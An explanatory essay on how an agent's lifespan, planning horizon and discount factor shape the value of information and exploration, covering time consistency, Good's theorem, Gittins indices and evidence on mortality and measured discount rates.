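# How a long life changes what an agent should learn, gather and do, and how well discounting describes it

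## Lifespan, planning horizon, discounting and the value of information

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions for their consequences, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. How long an agent expects to last affects which action is best. An agent with a long future has more chances to use what it learns or acquires now, and more to lose if it ends early. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists mostly study such choices with discounting, a model in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

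Two agents do the same work with the same kind of tool, each earning 10 units a day. One has ten days left and the other has ten thousand years, or about 3.65 million days. Each finds an unfamiliar tool and could spend a day testing it, earning nothing that day. The new tool has a one in ten chance of yielding 12 units a day. Otherwise it yields 5, and the agent will go back to the old one. One day of testing is enough to learn which yield the tool gives, and the agent never needs to test it again.

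The test takes up 10 units of work. It has a one in ten chance of adding 2 units to every later day, which averages 0.2 units a day. The agent with ten days left would have nine days to benefit, so it expects to gain only 1.8 units and should leave the tool alone. The agent with ten thousand years left expects to gain about 730,000 units. The expected gain equals the lost work when an agent has 51 days left.

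### Four things that "a long future" can mean

Only lifespan affected the decision in that example, because the example held three other quantities fixed. One is the planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent looks when it chooses. Suppose the agent with ten thousand years only ever adds up gains over the next thirty days. It then puts the gain from the test at 5.8 units and refuses it, on that day and every day after. Such a short horizon can be reasonable. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes that programs for chess and similar games often cut off their search at a fixed depth, because the tree of possible moves would otherwise grow too large.

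An agent may also plan to the end of its life but give distant rewards very little weight. If each day's reward counts nine-tenths as much as the previous day's, the tool's future gains are worth 1.8 units today, and the agent with ten thousand years turns down the test. The gains are also worth 1.8 units to the agent with ten days left. This match follows from the arithmetic of discounting, which is explained below.

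The value of a test also depends on how long its result stays useful. If the materials change every twenty days and make the result obsolete, the test brings in 4 units however long the agent lives. *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma* (Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues, 2014) models a creature or company that divides its effort between gathering knowledge and gathering energy, with separate parameters for length of life and the rate at which knowledge decays. In the model, an agent with a short life should invest little in learning. An agent with a longer life should invest more, but only up to a point, and faster decay makes exploring less valuable. The levelling-off comes partly from the assumption that each extra piece of knowledge adds less than the last. Still, the model shows why a long life alone does not determine how much an agent should learn.

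### The discounted sum

Write r₀ for the reward an agent gets now, r₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. A step can be a day, a year or a tick of a processor's clock. The discounted sum is

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the branch of computer science in which programs learn from rewards, gives the example of γ = 0.99: a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. At γ = 0 only the present reward counts. The factor also does a mathematical job. Without it, the rewards of an endless life can add up to infinity, and one infinite total is no better than another. With γ below 1 and no reward larger than 1, the sum can never exceed 1/(1−γ).

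Economists trace the model to a short paper that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. He worked in continuous time, where the weight on a reward at time t is e^(−ρt) and ρ is the discount rate. The two versions agree when γ = e^(−ρ), so a rate of 5 per cent a year means a yearly factor of about 0.95. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson wanted the model as a way to measure how much satisfaction people get from income, which he would infer from how they spread their spending over time. He took a constant rate "for simplicity", and he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that a person maximises a sum of this form.

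Exponential discounting has a better foundation in one special case, which matters a good deal for long lives. In this case, the agent values a given reward equally whenever it arrives, but at every step it has a probability of 1−γ of coming to an end and collecting nothing more. Its chance of surviving to collect a reward t steps away is therefore γᵗ. Multiplying each reward by the chance of receiving it and adding up the results gives exactly the discounted sum.

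Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set out this identity and give the examples of a robot being shut down, an engine failing and an organism dying. Impatience, interest rates and the prospect of being richer later can all produce the same formula, so *Reinforcement Learning* makes too strong a claim when it presents the discount factor as reflecting the chance of an ending in general. But the survival interpretation is the one that connects discounting to lifespan.

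On that reading, the agent's expected life is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) steps, counting the present step. At γ = 0.9 this is ten steps. This explains the match in the tool example, where an agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day values the future as if it expected to live ten days on average. Some works leave out the present step. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the mean lifetime as γ/(1−γ), which is 19 periods for a factor of 0.95 rather than 20. The difference is negligible for long lives.

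The number 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, also roughly measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks, whatever its reason for discounting. A second measure, the half-weight horizon, is the number of upcoming steps that together carry half the weight the agent gives to its remaining future. For a constant γ it is ln 2 / ln(1/γ).

| Discount factor per step | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-weight horizon (steps) | Weight on a reward 100 steps away |
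|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 0.90 |

When the discount factor is close to 1, a small change in it has a large effect on the planning horizon. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, makes the horizon ten times as long.

Neither horizon is a wall. More than a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon in every row of the table. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the reader choose how much of the future to leave out. At γ = 0.99, covering all but 1 per cent of the weight takes 459 steps, more than four times the effective horizon. Under the survival reading the half-weight horizon has a plain meaning too: it is the median life. Of many agents with a survival chance of 0.99 per step, half are gone after about 69 steps, and a long-lived minority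 pulls the average up to 100. (The names vary between authors. Hutter uses "effective horizon" for the half-weight measure and "quasi-horizon" for 1/(1−γ). When he remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 plans no more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead, the two measures are 14 and 20.)

The planning horizon that a discount factor implies depends on the length of a step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a control engineering paper, considers an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 steps, which gives a discount factor of about 0.999998. With the same hourly steps, even a factor of 0.99 would imply an expected lifetime of only about four days.

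The survival reading assumes that the hazard rate, the chance of ending per unit of time, never changes. An agent with a constant hazard rate does not age, so after a thousand steps it has the same expected future as it did at the start. But the agent with exactly ten days left has a chance of 1 of collecting a reward during those days and 0 afterwards, and no single γ reproduces those weights. Dewanto and Gallagher also warn that the formula may go wrong if the chance of ending depends on where the agent is or what it does, a problem that matters more for long lives. For example, a driver who can slow down can change her own chance of survival.

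### Keeping to a plan

An agent is time-consistent if it makes the best plan it can today and, having learned nothing new, still wants to carry it out tomorrow. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, concluded that a consumer who spreads a stock of goods over time is in general not time-consistent.

An agent can reverse its plan only because time has passed. Suppose it gives a weight of 1 to rewards today, 0.8 to rewards tomorrow and 0.7 to rewards the day after, and must choose between 10 units tomorrow and 12 units the day after. Today, the 10 units are worth 8 and the 12 units are worth 8.4, so it plans to wait for the 12. The next day, the 10 units are available immediately and worth 10, while the 12 units are still a day away and worth 9.6, so it takes the 10.

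The reversal happens because the first day of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth but the second reduces it by only an eighth, so the relative weight of two dates changes as they approach. To prevent every such reversal, each further step of delay must reduce the value by the same fraction, which means the weights must be 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Strotz proved this for weights that depend on the time between now and the reward. In his example, a constant discount rate makes the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the plan doesn't change. As Fievet points out, Samuelson had already remarked in 1937 that his consumer would make the same decisions if he planned afresh at every instant.

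An agent can be consistent and still be impatient. With γ = 0.8, it takes the 10 units in the example whether it is asked today or tomorrow. The result also doesn't determine what γ should be.

The proof also allows for weights attached to calendar dates instead of distances, which never produce a reversal, whatever their shape. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to it because it is his birthday, its importance does not change as the day approaches. A fixed lifespan and a sliding planning horizon therefore affect plans differently. An agent that will end on a known date gives full weight to every day before it and none to the days after, and it keeps to its plans. An agent that always looks ten days ahead, with the window sliding forward each morning, will plan to take 5 units on the tenth day over 8 units on the eleventh, because the eleventh lies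 outside its window. It will reverse that choice the next morning, when the eleventh day comes into view. Hutter notes more generally that moving horizons can lead to agents that change their minds.

Strotz saw two options for an agent that knows it will later change its plans. It can bind itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him up. Strotz did this himself by asking for his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, which meant giving up the interest. Or the agent can choose the best plan among those it will actually follow.

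### What information is worth

The value of information is how much an agent's expected reward rises when it learns something before choosing. In the tool example, an agent that had to pick a tool for the day without a test would pick the old one, for 10 units, because the new one averages only 5.7. If it could first learn which kind of new tool it had found, it would use the new one in the tenth of cases where it is better and the old one otherwise, for an average of 10.2 units. The information is therefore worth 0.2 units for each day of use.

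A test of the new tool has value only because it can change what the agent does. If the new tool could never yield more than 9 units, the agent would keep using the old one whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time is also worth nothing for a single day's work. Because good tools are rare, a favourable result raises the chance that this one is good only from 10 to about 31 per cent, and the agent should still use the old tool. At 99 per cent accuracy, a favourable result does change the choice, and the test is worth about 0.15 units.

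The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument in 1967 that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected reward, and raises it if there is any chance that the finding will change the decision for the better. Let A be the action that seems best before the agent looks. A is still available whatever the agent finds, so the best action given the finding has an expected reward at least as high as A's. This holds for every possible finding, so it also holds for the average over findings, weighted by their probabilities. Looking first is therefore expected to do at least as well as choosing A straight away.

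Others made this argument before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey left another in an unpublished note. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, also credits L. J. Savage and extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light.

The conclusion holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted version clearly false. "Free" must mean that looking has no drawbacks of its own, such as taking time or spoiling a surprise. Looking must not alter the facts on which success depends, as it would if a rival could see the agent looking and respond. The agent must also revise its probabilities correctly and then act on them. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average result,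 judged beforehand. Any one finding can mislead, and the test that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally lead an agent to work with a tool that yields 5.

Under those conditions, the theorem applies equally to an agent with ten days and an agent with ten thousand years. Their lifespans make a difference when they must give something up to get information. Much information comes only from acting, so an agent gives up the reward it could have earned by acting differently. Researchers call trying an option to learn about it exploration, and using the option that now looks best exploitation. The simplest problem that involves both is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. An agent faces several machines. Each pays out at random from its own fixed distribution, which the agent does not know, and each pull reveals one payout from the chosen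 machine and nothing about the others. The agent must decide whether to pull the machine with the best average so far or the one it knows least about.

Leike observes that an agent can easily do well in a bandit problem in the very long run. For instance, it can pull a random arm with probability 1/t at step t and otherwise pull the best arm so far, so that it explores less and less but never stops. Keeping losses small along the way is harder, but the Gittins index solves this problem exactly when the discount factor is constant and the arms are independent. In Leike's account, an exploring agent generally gives up reward now and risks falling into a trap from which it cannot recover. Bandits are safer to explore than most real environments because they have no traps. A bad arm wastes one pull, and every other arm is still available at the next step.

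## Whether a long life makes an agent patient

A long life makes an agent patient if a known, fixed chance of ending is its only reason to discount, because its effective horizon then equals its expected life. An agent that will last for ten thousand years may still give little weight to the far future if it has other reasons to discount. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) traces discounting to three broad origins: plain impatience, the risk of never collecting the reward, and a change in the standard that gives the reward its value, as when inflation reduces what a sum of money can buy.

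Independent reasons for discounting the future add up. Suppose a woman has a 1 per cent risk of dying each year, loses 3 per cent of her stores each year to rot and theft, and gives each later year 1 per cent less weight merely because it is later. Her discount rate is about 5 per cent, so her horizon is about 20 years. If she became immortal, the rate would fall to 4 per cent and her horizon would grow to 25 years.

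### The agent's own death

In *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965), Menahem Yaari studied a consumer who does not know when she will die and gets no satisfaction from leaving money behind. He showed that she plans her spending as if her current risk of death were added to her discount rate. A lower risk of death lengthens her expected life and makes her more patient.

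The effect disappears if she can buy a fair annuity, a contract that pays her while she lives and nothing afterwards. The insurer keeps the money of customers who die, so it can pay the survivors more. With interest at 3 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of death, survivors earn about 5.1 per cent. The extra return cancels the extra discounting caused by the risk of death, so her spending rises or falls from year to year just as it would if she were certain to live. A longer life therefore doesn't make her more patient.

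Yaari's consumer also has to be alive to enjoy her money. Someone who plants an oak wood for her grandchildren doesn't need to be alive when it matures, so her own risk of dying gives her no reason to discount its value.

In evolutionary biology, a fall in mortality can leave the discount rate unchanged. Natural selection gives less weight to a child born later in a parent's life because the parent may die first and because, in a growing population, a later child makes up a smaller share of the total. The discount rate is therefore the mortality rate plus the population's growth rate, as Tannira and Bettencourt set out. If mortality falls by half a percentage point at every age and fertility stays the same, the population grows half a point faster, so the discount rate stays the same and selection does not favour waiting any longer to reproduce. This depends on the population having room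 to grow. If crowding keeps numbers constant by reducing births, the growth rate stays at zero and lower mortality does favour patience.

### Rewards that spoil, and the cost of going without

A reward may disappear before an agent can collect it, even if the agent survives. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, give the examples of a debtor defaulting and a rival raiding an animal's food store. A constant risk of such a loss discounts the reward exponentially, just as a constant risk of death does.

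These risks can be far larger than the risk of death. Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer (2017) report in *Stuff goes wrong, so act now* that survey teams in their Kenyan fieldwork typically fail to find 10 to 15 per cent of respondents a year later, even though taking part usually earns respondents about half a day's wage. People could also earn half a day's wage by sending a text message on a set date, but when the date was a month away, about half of them forgot. A long-lived agent loses as much as a short-lived one when a business partner disappears or someone forgets a promise.

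Waiting can be harmful even when the reward is certain to arrive. If someone sleeping on the street has to wait eight months for the money to rent a room, they spend those months outside. Mell, Baumard and André (2019), in *Time is money*, include this harm in a model of an individual that can put resources into reproduction or into its own "capital", which includes its body, shelter and tools. Capital makes the individual more productive or safer, but each extra unit helps less than the last. An individual with little capital should therefore be impatient even if it runs no risk of losing the reward, because it gains so much from starting to build capital early.

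In the version of the model with constant mortality, a growing individual discounts resources at the rate at which one more unit of capital would produce new resources. It stops growing when that rate has fallen to the mortality rate. Lower mortality therefore lets it grow for longer and become more patient in the end, but at any given level of capital while growing, it is no more patient than a shorter-lived individual. An agent with ten thousand years to live but no other resources thus has good reason to hurry. This impatience applies only to things the agent can put to use, and gives it no reason to care less about later satisfaction.

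### Preferring sooner for its own sake

An agent has a pure time preference if it prefers to receive a reward earlier even when it is sure to survive, the reward is safe and it has no use for the reward in the meantime. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought this preference unreasonable. He accepted that later goods are often less certain, but denied that a moment's place in time is itself a reason to care about it more or less. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Ramsey was discussing how much a nation should save, so Sidgwick's argument, which covers a single person's life, bears more directly on a long-lived agent. Both thought that a pain matters just as much if it comes later. A person who accepts two hours of pain next year to avoid one hour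 today makes her life worse overall, and her only reason is that the one hour would come sooner.

One defence of pure time preference is that an agent without it would have to give up too much. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in the 1990s that if investment pays and the future is long, treating all generations equally requires the early ones to save an unacceptable share of what they have. The same arithmetic applies to the early years of a long life. Tannira and Bettencourt consider an agent that lives off a growing stock and gets equal satisfaction from each doubling of its consumption. It does best by consuming a fraction 1−γ of the stock at each step, which is 5 per cent at γ = 0.95 and 0.01 per cent at γ = 0.9999. If the stock grows by 5 per cent a year, the agent with γ = 0.9999 spends about a five-hundredth of its income. On this view, a theory that requires so much austerity is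 mistaken, and some time preference is reasonable.

Two replies weaken this defence. First, much of the austerity comes from assuming that an extra unit is worth half as much once consumption has doubled. If satisfaction levels off faster, so that the extra unit is worth a quarter as much, an agent with the same returns and no time preference spends about half its income. Second, Arrow's early generations make sacrifices for other people, whereas the agent gets the benefit itself. Neither reply proves that time preference is irrational, and someone who simply has it may not be persuaded by either.

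A long life doesn't by itself make an agent patient, because it doesn't remove a pure preference for earlier rewards. At a pure discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a reward a thousand years away has about 1/22,000 of the weight of the same reward today, even if the agent is certain to be alive then.

### Caring about a later self

The argument that an agent should wait because it will receive the later benefit itself assumes that it will still be the same agent in the sense that matters. According to Institut Louis Bachelier's *Rational time preference and the life horizon* (2024), economists who consider preference for the present misguided assume that the self stays the same throughout life.

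In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival includes psychological connectedness, meaning direct links such as memories, intentions a person later carries out, and lasting beliefs, desires and character traits. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over the years, so Parfit thought a person could rationally care less about a later self with whom she has few such links. Because this discount depends on psychological change rather than elapsed time, someone who slept for a century and woke with her mind unaltered would have no reason of this kind to discount her life after waking.

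Parfit imagined beings whose bodies last forever but whose psychological connections hold only over limited periods. Suppose such a being's connection to its present self halves every 20 years, and it cares about its future in proportion to that connection. Then the next 60 years matter to it as much as about 25 years of full concern would, and the next 10,000 years as much as about 29. Extending its life from 60 years to 10,000 therefore adds only about a seventh to the weight of its future.

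Many people resist this. Bernard Williams pointed out in *The Self and the Future* (1970) that a person who learns he will be tortured tomorrow is not comforted to hear that he will lose his memories first. If fear is a good guide, concern for oneself doesn't fade as connectedness weakens. Parfit didn't think the discount made it acceptable to ruin one's own old age. If a distant later self is in some ways like another person, harming it may be wrong for the same reason that harming another person is.

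Changing goals raise a related problem, even for an agent that cares fully about its later self. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals with age, so he signs a document giving the land away and asks his wife never to let him revoke it. For the young man, losing his ideals is much like dying, because anything he leaves to his older self's discretion is lost to his cause. If an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of permanently turning against its present goals, those goals have an effective horizon of about 100 years, however long the agent survives.

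Luc Arrondel and André Masson scored people's preferences in five waves of a French household survey between 2007 and 2020 and found that time preference was stable overall, according to a summary by the Institut Louis Bachelier. But the survey covers only 13 years, and a mind that lives for several centuries has much more time to change. An agent whose memories and goals stayed fixed would not have this problem.

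### Not seeing the distant future clearly

The economist Arthur Pigou made a point similar to Ramsey's remark about weak imagination. He wrote in 1920 that "our telescopic faculty is defective", so that future pleasures look smaller than they are. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models this idea with an agent that has no time preference but can't see distant rewards clearly.

The agent has to estimate u, the true value of a reward t steps away. It imagines the reward and arrives at a signal s, which is u plus a random error. The errors average out to zero, but their variance grows in proportion to the distance and equals σ_ε²t. The agent also knows what rewards of this kind are usually like: their values have a mean of μ and a variance of σ_u². If the errors and the values both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average of the signal and the usual value:

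estimate = μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε²t)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by σ_u² gives D(t) = 1/(1+αt), where α = σ_ε²/σ_u². Here α is the variance that each further step adds to the error, divided by the variance among the rewards. It is high if forecasts quickly get noisier with delay, or if rewards of this kind vary little. In the second case, the agent does well to ignore a noisy signal and assume the usual value.

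If α = 0.1 and the usual value is zero, a reward worth 12 units looks worth 12 when it is immediate, 6 on average when it is ten steps away and 1.2 when it is ninety steps away. An agent that takes 8 units now over 12 units in ten steps is therefore choosing the option that looks larger to it, though an observer would think it impatient.

The agent also changes its mind as the rewards get closer. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 steps, the 8 units look worth 2 on average and the 12 units look worth 2.4, so most such agents prefer the 12. Once the 30 steps have passed, most take the 8. Strotz's consumer, who foresees that kind of reversal, may want to commit himself in advance, but Gabaix and Laibson's agent doesn't, because it expects to have better information when it chooses later.

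The agent's estimate of a distant reward moves towards the usual value, which need not be zero. With α = 0.1 and a usual value of 1, a reward worth 3 looks worth 2 on average at ten steps, while a reward worth 0.5 looks better than it is, at 0.75. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the usual value is often near zero, partly because good and bad events are both common. But an agent that expected distant rewards to be large in general would not neglect the far future, and would only have trouble telling one distant reward from another.

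The formula for α does not include lifespan. A longer life does increase the total weight given to the future, but that total grows slowly. With α = 0.1, the weights add up to about 70 over the next ten thousand steps and about 139 over the next ten million, so making a life a thousand times as long only roughly doubles the total.

Having lived a long time may do more to make an agent patient than having a long time left to live. Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts that experience and careful thought improve forecasts and so make choices more patient. They cite studies in which older adults discounted less than younger ones, and in which people chose more patiently when they had an extra hour to think about how to schedule a task. These findings fit the model but also allow other explanations, since older adults differ from younger ones in many ways besides experience.

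### Mortality compared with measured discount rates

Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality is not the main source of discounting, because mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times smaller than those observed in people and animals. The studies behind this claim suggest an even larger gap. If mortality were the main source, longer lives would make agents much more patient in practice.

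Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer, whom Mell and colleagues cite, combined survey answers from 53 countries with mortality data from the World Health Organization. On average, respondents valued a payment a year away at 46 per cent of the same payment today, so they would want more than 116 per cent interest to wait. Their average risk of dying within the year, judging by deaths between the ages of 15 and 50, was 0.148 per cent. Mortality alone could explain their answers only if they overestimated that risk by a factor of 769. Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer note that other methods find lower discount rates, but expect a substantial gap to remain.

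Countries with higher mortality discounted more steeply, with a modest correlation of −0.36 between mortality and the discount factor. Mortality may have some influence, or poverty may raise both mortality and discounting. Ruggeri et al. tested 13,629 people in 61 countries and found that choices over time were associated with economic inequality and broader financial circumstances, which fits the poverty explanation at least as well as the mortality one.

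The risk of death seems far too small to explain how steeply animals discount delayed rewards in the laboratory. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, note that laboratory studies often find a reward losing half its value in a few seconds. If the risk of death were the only reason, halving a reward's value every five seconds would imply a life expectancy of about seven seconds. For an animal with a year left to live, that overstates the risk by a factor of more than four million.

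Animals face other interruptions too, such as thieves and escaping prey. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, judge that the interruption rates needed to explain the data are probably much higher than any in nature, though they add that almost nobody has measured those rates carefully. Henly, Ostdiek and colleagues (2008), in *The discounting-by-interruptions hypothesis*, tested the idea on captive blue jays by varying the frequency and length of interruptions, and the birds' choices did not support it.

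The tests probably account for some of the gap in animals. Blanchard and Hayden gave four rhesus monkeys a standard choice between sooner and later rewards and a computerised foraging task, in which they decided when to leave a patch of food. The monkeys were much more patient when foraging, and their discounting in the standard task predicted their foraging poorly. Stephens, Kerr and Fernández-Juricic (2004) also look for an explanation of impulsive choice that doesn't involve discounting, in *Impulsiveness without discounting*, the other work that Tannira and Bettencourt cite for the gap. If they are right, the laboratory rates are weak evidence of how much animals value the future, and comparing those rates with mortality reveals little about patience.

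Mortality may matter more for decisions that span decades. Tannira and Bettencourt model the choice of when to retire with mortality as the only source of discounting. Their model gives retirement ages between 62 and 67, close to those in the United States. But to get these ages, they had to assume a yearly risk of death of about 0.7 per cent at 65, lower than the roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent in life tables.

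If an agent has to be present to collect its rewards, can't insure against its own end and has no liking for delay as such, its hazard rate therefore sets a minimum for its discount rate, and a short life means a short horizon. A long life lowers the minimum, but other sources of discounting can keep the rate well above it, so a long-lived agent need not be patient. People in the 53 countries valued a payment a year away at 46 per cent of what it would be worth to them now, and abolishing death would have raised that to less than 46.1 per cent.

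## How a longer future changes the worth of information

A patient agent has more to gain from information, whatever the reason for its patience. Tannira and Bettencourt show how much more with a two-option bandit problem. The safe option pays F at every step. The risky option pays 1 at every step if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The agent believes the risky option is good with probability ψ, where ψ < F < 1. A single trial reveals whether it is good.

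### The price of one trial

On the step when the agent tries the risky option, it expects ψ instead of F, so the trial costs F − ψ. If the option is good, the agent earns 1 instead of F at every later step. If it is bad, the agent goes back to the safe option and loses nothing more. On average, the trial therefore adds ψ(1 − F) to each later step. The discounted weights of those later steps add up to γ/(1−γ). The trial is worth making if

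ψ(1 − F) × γ/(1−γ) > F − ψ

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and gathering the terms in F turns this into a limit on how much the safe option may pay:

F < ν, where ν = ψ/(1 − γ + γψ)

This ν is the risky option's Gittins index, the sure payment per step at which the agent is indifferent between taking it for ever and being free to try the option. Take a risky option with a one in ten chance of being good:

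| Discount factor | Effective horizon (steps) | Gittins index when ψ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

The option's expected payoff is 0.1 in every row. The excess over 0.1 is how much the agent would give up per step for the chance to learn. An agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps will leave a safe option that yields 0.9 to try this one, even though the trial yields nothing nine times out of ten.

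The index can't go above 1, because no reward in this problem is greater than 1. Lengthening the horizon from 2 steps to 10 adds 0.34 to the index, while lengthening it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.07. An agent that already has a long future therefore becomes only slightly more willing to experiment if that future gets longer.

Tannira and Bettencourt also treat the trial as an investment. If the safe option yields 0.5, the agent gives up 0.4 to gain an average of 0.05 at each later step, a return of 12.5 per cent per step. It should invest if that return is higher than its discount rate. Information is a poor investment for an agent that is already doing nearly as well as it could. If the safe option yields 0.9, for example, the agent gives up 0.8 to gain 0.01 per step, a return of only 1.25 per cent, and needs 80 later steps to break even.

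### A known end and a constant hazard

The same calculation works for an agent that doesn't discount but will end after exactly N steps. With ψ = 0.1 and F = 0.5, it needs eight later steps to make up for the loss from the trial, so it is indifferent when N = 9, counting the trial itself. The discounting agent is indifferent when γ/(1−γ) = 8, or γ = 8/9, which also gives it an effective horizon of nine steps.

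So in this problem discounting captures lifespan exactly, for any F and ψ. A successful trial adds the same amount to every later step, so the agent only needs to know the total weight of those steps. That total is N − 1 for a fixed life and 1/(1−γ) − 1 for a discounting agent. The middle column of the table therefore also gives the number of steps left in a fixed life.

The two agents behave differently over time. An agent that starts with 100 steps will at first give up a safe payment of up to almost 0.92 to make the trial. This limit falls to 0.53 with ten steps left, 0.18 with two left and 0.1 at the last step, because the agent can no longer use anything it learns. An agent with a constant 1 per cent risk of ending at each step also starts with a limit of 0.92, but its limit is still 0.92 if it survives a thousand steps, because its risk of ending doesn't change.

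Suppose that new risky options turn up occasionally and that the safe option yields 0.5. The agent with 100 steps tests the risky options it meets early on and ignores any that turn up in its last eight steps. The agent with a constant hazard is right to test every one, even just before its end, because it can't know that its end is near. A constant discount factor of 0.99 describes the first agent's behavior wrongly near the end. With five steps left, discounting at that rate still favors a trial that loses 0.2 units on average.

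Most real lives fall between these cases. If the hazard rises gradually with age, interest in new information should fade gradually too.

### Gittins's theorem

John Gittins proved in the 1970s that the index also solves much larger problems. In these problems, an agent has several uncertain options, and each option's state is what the agent knows about it. At every step the agent uses one option and collects a reward, and that option moves to a new state with probabilities the agent can calculate. Gittins showed that the agent maximizes its expected discounted reward by always using the option whose index is currently highest.

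Suppose an agent uses only one option and can stop at any time. Each stopping rule gives a ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted number of steps, and the option's index is the highest of these ratios. For the risky option, the best rule is to stop after one step if it is bad and never to stop if it is good. The expected discounted reward is then ψ/(1−γ), and the expected discounted number of steps is ψ/(1−γ) + (1−ψ). Their ratio is ψ/(1 − γ + γψ), the same formula as before.

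The theorem greatly reduces the computation needed. Ten options that can each be in 100 states have 10²⁰ combinations of states, and a direct calculation would have to find the best choice for each combination. The agent can instead calculate ten separate sets of indices, because an option's index depends only on that option and the discount factor.

The theorem has strict conditions. It requires a constant discount factor, independent options and a future with no fixed end. The agent must use one option at a time and learn about an option only by using it. An option must stay exactly as it was while the agent is using another. Rewards must also be limited enough for their discounted sums to be finite.

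The condition about the end matters most for lifespan. Suppose an agent has three days left. It can do an errand that pays 3 units once, or learn a craft that pays nothing on the first day and 4 units on every day after that. Over three days the craft averages about 2.67 units a day, which is less than 3. An index rule would therefore choose the errand first, and the agent would collect 3, 0 and 4 units, for a total of 7. If it went straight to the craft, it would collect 8.

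If the agent instead has a one in three chance of ending after each day, its expected life is still three days. The craft again has an index of 2.67, and is worth 8 units in total whenever the agent starts it. If the agent does the errand first, it gets 3 units and has a two in three chance of surviving to start the craft, for an expected total of 8.33. Starting with the craft yields only 8, so the index rule correctly puts the errand first. The two agents should therefore act differently, even though they have the same expected life and compute the same indices. This is because the errand uses up one of the first agent's three days, while the second agent, if it survives the errand, still expects three more.

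### How much an agent learns over its whole life

One trial was enough to learn everything about the risky option. More often, a single result is partly luck, so the agent has to decide after each trial whether to run another.

Suppose a familiar option pays 0.25 at every step, and an unfamiliar one is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good option pays 1 with probability 1/2 at each step, so it averages 0.5, and a worthless one never pays. One payment proves that the unfamiliar option is good, and the agent then keeps using it. Each step without a payment lowers the probability that it is good, from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on.

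When that probability is p, another trial has a p/2 chance of a payment. It costs the agent 0.25 − p/2 now, and has a p/2 chance of adding 0.25 to every later step. The agent should go on trying as long as

(p/2) × (1 + 0.25γ/(1−γ)) > 0.25

A trial that doesn't pass this test can't be justified as a step towards later trials, because a further failure would only make those less attractive. The rule gives these results:

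| Effective horizon (steps) | Failures in a row before the agent gives up | Failures as a share of the horizon | Chance of giving up on a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 1 in 8 |
| 100 | 6 | 6% | 1 in 64 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% | 1 in 512 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.13% | 1 in 8,192 |

Each time the horizon becomes ten times as long, the agent is willing to make only three or four more trials. It therefore explores more when its future is longer, but spends a smaller share of that future exploring.

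Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985) that exploration has to grow at least this fast if an agent is to do well in the long run. They considered agents that don't discount, and required them to do well whatever the payoffs of the options turn out to be. An agent that always pulled the first machine would do perfectly when that machine happened to be best and badly otherwise, so the requirement excludes it. Over a life of T steps, any agent that meets the requirement must use each worse option at least about ln T / D times, where D measures how strongly each result from that option counts, on average, against its being as good as the best one. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are.)

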